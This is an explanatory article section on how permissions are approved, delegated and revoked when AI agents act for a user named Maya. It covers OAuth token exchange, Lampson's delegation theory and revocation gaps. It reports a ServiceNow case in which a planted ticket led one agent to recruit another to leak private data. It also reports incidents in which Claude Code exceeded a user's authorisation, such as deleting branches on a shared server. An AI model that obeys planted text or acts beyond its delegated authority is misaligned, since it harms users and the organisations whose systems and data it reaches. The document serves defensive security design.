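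More specific requests can also change people's decisions. In a study of 100 people by Li and colleagues, participants were 56–78% less likely to deny narrow requests for data than conventional OAuth requests. This suggests that people pay some attention to what an application asks for, but the study concerned privacy and didn't test whether more specific requests help people spot an attack.

Asking less often should leave people with more attention for each prompt. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests, without real participants, and MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of them, depending on the simulated user's habits. At the upper end, Maya would still see a prompt for more than half of her requests.

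Approval is therefore weak protection when people are asked for it often and about technical details. It is more useful for rare decisions whose details the person can check, such as a large payment to a new supplier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

### Requests that leave the details open

Maya's request for a summary was specific enough to rule out sending mail, but many requests are vaguer. If she told her agent to "deal with this month's invoices", she might want it to pay them, query any that look wrong or just file them. A grant could limit the total amount, the recipients and the time allowed, but it couldn't record which of these actions she wanted if she hadn't decided.

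Anthropic's incident log shows that this causes trouble even without an attacker. One user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project, and the agent deleted copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to cancel the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

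Anthropic built its automated check partly to catch such actions. A model compares the user's messages with the agent's tool calls and classifies each action as authorised or not. In an early test on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded the user's authorisation, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For instance, a user's request to tidy up a proposed code change didn't clearly include permission to overwrite the project's history.

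Sharma and colleagues suggest that an agent could repeat its interpretation of a request and ask the user to confirm it, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary. This works if the agent can determine the details before it starts. In a longer task, it may discover them along the way, and some of what it needs may not exist at the start. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) considers cases where a permitted action gives an agent a new resource that no earlier permission covered. The software then has to decide what the agent may do with it, and the user's original words may offer little guidance.

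Surapani and colleagues argue that people should also be able to trace an agent's actions and contest them afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow this while keeping the agent within what the user delegated. For Maya's invoices, this might mean a delay before each payment leaves her account and a record of the email that prompted it. She could then cancel a payment she didn't want, even if her original request had seemed to allow it. An email the agent has already sent to a stranger is much harder to take back.

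## What happens to permissions when agents delegate to other agents

Suppose Maya asks her main agent to handle her team's invoices, and that agent delegates the payments to a payment agent run by her employer's finance department. The service that moves the money receives a request from a program Maya may never have heard of, so the service needs a rule to determine whose permissions apply. Researchers worked on this problem for ordinary programs long before language models could call tools.

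### Speaking for someone else

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) builds a theory around one relation between principals. $A$ speaks for $B$, written $A \Rightarrow B$, if others may treat every statement by $A$ as a statement by $B$. For example, a terminal speaks for the user who is typing at it. The relation is transitive, so if $C \Rightarrow B$ and $B \Rightarrow A$, then $C \Rightarrow A$. The last program in a chain can therefore speak for the person at the start.

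A principal can create such a link by announcing it:

$$\big(A \text{ says } (B \Rightarrow A)\big) \text{ implies } (B \Rightarrow A)$$

Lampson and colleagues justify this rule by noting that $B$ could ask $A$ to make each statement, with the same effect, provided $A$ is competent and available. This justification is weaker when $B$ is an agent that a stranger's text can mislead. Maya would probably refuse if her agent asked her to request a payment to a stranger, but an agent that speaks for her can make the request without asking her.

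They advised people to hand over full authority only to recipients they trust as much as themselves. For other cases they defined a weaker form, "$B$ for $A$", meaning $B$ acting on behalf of $A$. To set it up, $A$ must delegate and $B$ must accept. A resource's access list can then name the combination, such as "payment agent for Maya". Fifty researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation used the resulting system by default, so the idea worked at least on that scale.

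*Overlaying Governance* (2026) adapts this work to agents. It treats unconditional "speaks for" as one of several kinds of delegation. Others apply only under stated conditions, allow only a fixed number of further delegations, or require several people to approve.

### Chains of web services

In *From ABAC to ZBAC*, Karp, Haury and Davis (2009) studied what happens when a person calls one web service and that service calls another. The second service could check the person's permissions or the first service's, and they concluded that often neither choice is right. If it checks the first service's permissions, the person may obtain things only the first service is allowed to have. If it checks the person's, the first service can do anything the person is allowed to do there, whether or not the person wants it done.

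In their example, Alice asks Bob's backup service to back up some data, and Bob uses Carol's copy service to do it. If access depends on Carol's own permissions, the copy will usually fail because Carol has no access to Alice's data. But if Alice names data that Carol may read and Alice may not, the copy will succeed, which is the Tymshare attack with an extra party in the middle.

Karp and colleagues propose sending the permissions along with the request. For example, Alice gives Bob permission to read her data, and Bob passes that permission on to Carol, along with permission to write to the backup storage. Carol then has only the permissions the job needs, and Alice and Bob can withdraw them afterwards.

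They also describe a US Navy project that had tried two ways to avoid the problem. One was to assume that the first service was completely trustworthy. The other was to have the second service accept only requests the user had signed, which reduced the first service to passing messages along. Neither would suit Maya's main agent, because hostile text can mislead it and its job is to decide which requests to make.

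### Impersonation and delegation in OAuth

OAuth's main tool for delegation chains is token exchange, which lets a program trade one token for another. The standard, *RFC 8693* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two results. With impersonation, the payment agent receives a token that identifies only Maya, so the payment service can't tell the agent from Maya. With delegation, the token identifies both and shows that the agent is acting for Maya.

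For Maya's invoices, an exchange could work as follows:

1. The main agent calls the payment agent and presents a token that represents Maya.
2. The payment agent sends this token to the authorization server as the subject token, which identifies the person it is acting for. It may also send an actor token, which identifies the payment agent itself.
3. The server validates what it receives, applies its own policy and issues a new token for the payment service.

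The actor token is optional, and without one the result can only be impersonation. If the payment agent sends both, the server may issue a token with an actor claim, called "act". When work has passed through several agents, the server can place one actor claim inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "scope": "pay",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "main-agent" }
  }
}
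```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. Under the standard, a service deciding on access must consider only the token's main contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the payment service must not base its decision on the whole chain.

Suppose the employer doesn't want its public chatbot to start payments, even through the payment agent. If the chatbot's name appears only as an earlier actor, the payment service may log the name but isn't allowed to refuse the request because of it. The authorization server could instead enforce the ban when it issues the token. An optional claim, "may_act", helps by naming who may act for the token's subject.

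The standard leaves several other protections to the authorization server:

- **Narrowing.** The new token may have fewer permissions than the old one, but nothing requires this. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a program can therefore receive scopes that an earlier agent in the chain never had.
- **Several services at once.** A request that names two scopes and two services asks for both scopes at both services. An agent that wants to read from one and write to the other would be asking to do both at each.
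- **Proof of who is asking.** The server may let a program exchange tokens without authenticating. Anyone who steals one token could then trade it for others.

*AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth pushes agent developers towards impersonation or broad API keys because its original design assumes a person giving consent and a single step from application to service. Token exchange with an actor claim is an alternative if developers send the optional token and servers record it.

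### One payment under three rules

The effect of a delegation rule is easier to see with explicit permissions. Let $U$ be Maya's, $O$ the main agent's and $P$ the payment agent's:

- $U$ = {read invoices, pay listed suppliers, edit Maya's calendar}
- $O$ = {read invoices, pay listed suppliers, search the web}
- $P$ = {read invoices, pay listed suppliers, add suppliers, read payroll}

When the payment agent acts for Maya, the system could set its permissions by any of three rules. It could intersect the permissions at each step, which leaves $U \cap O \cap P$ = {read invoices, pay listed suppliers}. It could let the payment agent inherit all of Maya's permissions, $U$. Or it could replace her permissions with the payment agent's own, $P$.

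Suppose an invoice contains hidden instructions or false details, and both agents act on them. The table assumes the payment agent has the tools to attempt each action.

| Action the attacker wants | Intersected | Inherited whole | Replaced by the last agent's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a new supplier and pay it | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Invite an outsider to Maya's meetings | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
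| Pay a listed supplier too much | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Replacement creates the classic confused deputy, because Maya's request leads to an action she isn't allowed to take. Inheritance prevents that but gives the payment agent access to a calendar it doesn't need. Intersection stops both attacks but not the overpayment.

Intersection has a drawback that this example doesn't show. The main agent reads strangers' invoices, so it is safer not to let it pay anyone, and the company may have created a separate payment agent for that reason. But if $O$ contains only {read invoices, search the web}, then $U \cap O \cap P$ = {read invoices}, and the payment agent can't pay either. Under this rule, the company would have to give the main agent every permission that its helpers need.

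Gallo's distinction between actions a principal may perform and those it is entitled to cause offers a way out. The main agent could have the right to request payments to listed suppliers without being able to make one. Let $K_i$ be the authority that the agent at step $i$ may exercise or pass on. Attenuation then requires

$$K_{i+1} \subseteq K_i$$

The *Five-Plane* architecture enforces this condition at the moment of delegation, so a dishonest intermediate agent can't widen the permissions it passes on. $K_0$ can be much smaller than $U$. If Maya wants one invoice paid, $K_0$ could contain only that payment.

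### How one ServiceNow agent recruited another

In Costello's ServiceNow test, which The Hacker News reported in November 2025, the agent that read the planted ticket had the job of reading and summarising tickets. It couldn't expose the private data by itself, so the planted text included an instruction to look for other agents that could carry out any step the first agent couldn't.

AppOmni explains that three default settings made this possible:

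- The language model had to support agent discovery, and both of the models that customers could choose did.
- Agents had to belong to the same team. ServiceNow grouped them automatically when a customer deployed them to the same chat channel.
- Agents had to be discoverable, and ServiceNow marked them that way when a customer published them.

A background component then searched the team for a suitable agent and found one that could read, create and update records. Costello writes that most users, and even administrators, don't know this component exists.

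A rule of intersection would have limited the second agent to what the first could do, so the second couldn't have copied the private text into the attacker's ticket. But the rule would also have made discovery nearly useless, because the feature exists for requests that one agent can't complete alone. A narrower rule could have allowed the first agent to request only the kinds of change needed to categorise a ticket.

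Costello recommends putting powerful tools in supervised mode, where a person reviews each action. He also recommends dividing agents into teams that each do one job, so that a harmless agent could no longer reach a powerful one. He acknowledges that an attacker could still misuse the abilities of agents within a team. Customers can make these changes without buying AppOmni's monitoring product.

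### What current systems enforce

While ServiceNow is one product, *Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, examines three widely used frameworks for building agents, along with MCP. Its two authors work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask whether the surrounding software still keeps each agent within its delegated authority.

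They list eight requirements. Among them, each action must be traceable to a person's grant, authority must only narrow as it passes along, revocation must reach the places that check access, and software outside the model must make the decision. They then looked at what each system provides by default:

| System | Method | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None |
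| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | None |
| MCP, July 2026 revision | Read the specification | One fully, five partly |

The scripted agent in the LangGraph test always attempted the forbidden action. That was appropriate for testing whether anything would stop the action, but it doesn't show how often a real model would attempt it. The three frameworks also aren't presented as authorization systems, and a company may have added its own checks, so the result applies to what developers start with rather than to working products.

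The ratings for MCP are less certain, because a second table in the same paper, which compares standards, has different ratings for MCP on key rotation, revocation and audit records. According to both tables, MCP doesn't require permissions to narrow at each step. In the second table, OAuth token exchange gets full marks for recording a chain, partial marks for narrowing authority and none for revocation, which fits the text of the standard.

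The authors also built a broker that issues a narrower, short-lived token at each step, ties it to the receiving agent and checks every tool call. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 when agents passed on one broad token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

The size of this gap follows from the set-up, because one sub-agent received every permission and the other only those its task required. A more useful finding is that the broker's figure depends on the task, not the size of the company's systems, so a company could add a thousand tools without giving an existing sub-agent access to any of them.

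The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens and withstood 11 attacks on its design. A stolen token did work when the thief could also present the victim agent's identity, as the authors expected. They haven't yet connected the broker to the frameworks or tested it with a live model. The broker also depends on someone choosing each sub-agent's permissions well, and DelegateGuard's tests showed that this is a weak point.

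### Stopping a task that is already under way

Maya may change her mind after the payment agent has started. In the system that Lampson and colleagues built, a delegation lasted about 30 minutes, and then the recipient had to request a renewal. If the sender's own authority came from someone else, the request passed up the chain. A chain of credentials was valid only until the first of them expired, so once the person at the top stopped renewing, every program below lost its authority within about half an hour.

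An agent that can make a payment every few seconds can make many payments in half an hour. Token exchange can leave an even longer gap, because the standard creates no lasting connection between the old token and the new one. Revoking the old token doesn't in general revoke the new one. The server may take the old token's expiry into account when it issues the new one, but it doesn't have to.

Suppose each token lasts an hour and the server ignores the old token's expiry when it issues a new one. Maya's token, issued at 9:00, expires at 10:00. At 9:59 the main agent exchanges it for one that lasts until 10:59, and at 10:58 the payment agent exchanges that for one that lasts until 11:58, so one hour of authority has become almost three. With $n$ tokens that each last a time $L$, the total can approach $nL$. If no token may outlast the one it came from, the limit is $L$ however long the chain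 is.

Shutting down the main agent doesn't solve this. The payment agent is a separate program with its own token, and it may keep working through its list of invoices unsupervised. Maya would sometimes want it to continue, for example if the main agent had crashed halfway through a job she still needed. The payment agent therefore needs a way to tell a crash from a cancellation.

Lampson and colleagues met a similar problem with jobs that had to continue after a user logged out. They suggested a separate, always-available service that would renew credentials on the user's behalf, and the user could tell it which jobs to keep alive. They didn't work out the details and called it a tricky balance of convenience, availability and security. For Maya, such a service would let the payment agent survive a crash and still give her one place to stop it.

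Suresh and Gao's system doesn't wait for tokens to expire. Whenever an agent uses a capability, the system checks every link from that agent back to the original grant, without relying on earlier checks. If Maya revokes any link, the next call fails. The checker needs an up-to-date record of revocations, though. If it can't reach that record, it must either block legitimate work or risk allowing an unwanted action.

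Revocation is harder when an agent has more than one delegator. Karp and colleagues describe a shared document that Bob can read because Alice asked its owner to give him access. Alice later wants that access removed, but Dave may have asked for it too. An ordinary access list doesn't record who asked, so removing Bob might stop him from doing Dave's work. *VERA* (2026) finds the same pattern in agents, such as when a scheduling agent and a billing agent have both authorised the same task agent. It proposes that revoking one delegation should remove only the authority that depended on it.

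Even perfectly revoking permissions may come too late for work in progress. A bank may process a queued payment instruction without checking the token again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) separates what remains authorised from whether work accepted earlier can still take effect. It requires a system to drain such work, so that nothing is left running; fence it off, so that its results can't take effect; or attach it to authority that is still valid. For Maya's payments, fencing would mean that the bank rejects any queued instruction from the cancelled task.

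An employer might also want to restrict an agent before anyone has revoked a permission. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers a payment agent whose own credential is still valid but which sits below an agent whose security has deteriorated. It separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may use now, so a warning about the main agent could pause payments without cancelling the grant. False alarms would interrupt legitimate work further down the chain.

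Controlling delegated permissions is easier inside one company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that an organisation can act on the whole system when it governs every agent, but not when other organisations' agents take part. Maya's employer can stop its own payment agent, but if that agent has passed work to a supplier's agent, the employer depends on the supplier to stop the second agent.

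### Better tokens, checks at the service or shorter chains

Two proposals aim to improve the tokens. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for preserving and validating a chain across several exchanges, which the existing standard lacks. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors in different kinds of token. Both are early drafts, so companies can't yet expect other companies' services to support them.

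A better record would help investigators and might let services evaluate more of the chain. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses that recording a chain doesn't narrow the permissions passed along it. A token can list every agent accurately and still give the last one far too much access. Comparing permissions between companies is also difficult because, as *AI Identity* notes, services have no shared vocabulary for scopes. Software may be unable to tell whether one company's "manage invoices" is broader than another's "create payments". Restrictable tokens such as macaroons avoid part of this problem because a holder can only add conditions, but the final service still has to interpret those conditions.

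A check at the final service can examine the actual request. The payment service receives the amount and the recipient, and it can compare them with Maya's permissions even if an agent earlier in the chain is dishonest. But it can't see what happened elsewhere, so it may miss a harmful combination of permitted actions, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing it to an outsider. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combinations as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

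Shorter chains mean fewer agents that text can mislead and fewer tokens that someone may have to revoke. A company can often shorten them by changing its settings, as Costello's advice about teams shows. Suresh and Gao's system requires an explicit rule for which types of agent may delegate to which, and each rule sets a maximum depth. Merging agents is the wrong way to shorten a chain, because an agent that both read invoices and paid them would have permission to pay while reading a stranger's text.

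For a company that runs all its own agents, the most useful first steps are to restrict which agents can call one another and to check each consequential action where it takes effect, neither of which requires a new standard. Narrower tokens then limit what a compromised agent can attempt at services with weak checks. When agents belong to different companies, common token formats matter more, because each service has to interpret a delegation chain it didn't create.

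### A valid chain behind an unwanted payment

Suppose all these protections work. Maya's grant covers payments to listed suppliers, each agent has passed on no more permissions than it received, and nobody has revoked anything. An attacker breaks into a listed supplier's systems and sends a £4,200 invoice from the supplier's usual address, when the team owes only £420. The main agent reads the invoice and asks the payment agent to pay it. The payment service checks every signature and permission, finds nothing wrong, and sends the supplier £4,200.

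The chain proves that Maya gave the main agent authority to pay suppliers and that the main agent passed it on, but it contains no evidence about why either agent chose this amount. Lampson and colleagues built a similar limit into their theory. They wrote that when one principal quotes another, the quoted principal may never have made the statement, because the one quoting "could be mistaken or lying". Delegation is an agreement to act on the quotation despite that risk.

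Their system could also write a complete proof of each access decision to an audit log, and every step of the proof for the inflated invoice would be correct.

*Delegation Without Trust* lists confused deputy attacks among the threats its broker blocks. But the broker checks only the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked it, which program is presenting it and whether the action falls within the token's limits. These checks can keep a misled payment agent away from the payroll, but the broker would still approve the £4,200 payment unless someone had set a lower limit on the token before the invoice arrived.
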